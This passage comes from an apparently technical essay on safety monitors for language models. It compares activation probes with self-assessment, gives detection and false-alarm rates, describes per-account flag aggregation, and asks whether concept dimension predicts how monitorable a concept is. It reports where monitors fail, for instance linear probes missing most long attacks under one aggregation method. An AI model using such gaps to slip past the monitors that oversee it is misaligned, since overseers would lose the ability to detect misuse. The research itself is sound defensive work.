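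The extra computation lets the model detect new kinds of harm. In a test described in the same report, Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, and the model still caught 80% to more than 90% of the fraud. A linear probe can't apply a general understanding of harm in this way, so it works on an unfamiliar category only if that category happens to lie along the probe's direction.

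Self-assessment depends much more on the model's ability than probing does. According to 凤凰网, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught about 16% of harmful conversations with the smallest of four models and 96% with the largest. Oldfield and colleagues' best five-degree probes had a test F1 score of 84.3 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 85.8 on one with 8 billion. The two results come from different tests, but a probe seems to be the better choice for a small model.

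To reduce the burden of false alarms, Anthropic's system also groups flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. Suppose an innocent account has 100 conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. It averages one flag a day, and if the errors are independent, it gets five or more on only 0.3% of days. An account with ten harmful conversations a day, each with a 90% chance of a flag, gets at least five almost every day. The errors aren't fully independent, since a legitimate security researcher may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Even so, grouping can improve precision far more than a slightly better probe can, and it works with any monitor.

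### Whether dimension predicted success

Kramár et al. and Oldfield et al. built their monitors without first measuring how many dimensions the concept takes up, so their results test only indirectly whether that measurement is useful. The most informative results are from Gemini, where linear probes missed either 99.1% or 1.7% of long attacks, depending on how the monitor combined the token scores. Both versions read the activations along a single direction, so counting directions could not have predicted the difference.

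The results for polynomial probes give more support to the idea that dimension matters. Shah and colleagues had measured a dimension of 1 for harmfulness, and consistent with this, linear probes came within 1.4 points of much larger ones on WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat, however, the linear probe gave over 50% more false alarms than the degree-5 probe. Measuring the dimension on one dataset would not have revealed this gap, which appeared only when the prompts and labelling rules changed.

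A concept's dimension count is also unlikely to help predict how easy the concept is to monitor. A linear yes-or-no probe always has rank one, so its rank can't distinguish concepts that are easy to monitor from those that aren't. Spread and intrinsic dimension do vary between concepts, but often for reasons unrelated to how well a probe separates the classes.

To test directly whether a concept's dimension predicts how well a probe detects it in new text, a researcher could measure the dimensions of many concepts in the same way on training data and train the same type of probe for each. The researcher would then count the cases each probe misses on texts from a new source at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If probes for lower-dimensional concepts missed fewer cases, even among probes that were equally accurate on held-out training data, dimension would provide information that an ordinary accuracy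 test doesn't.
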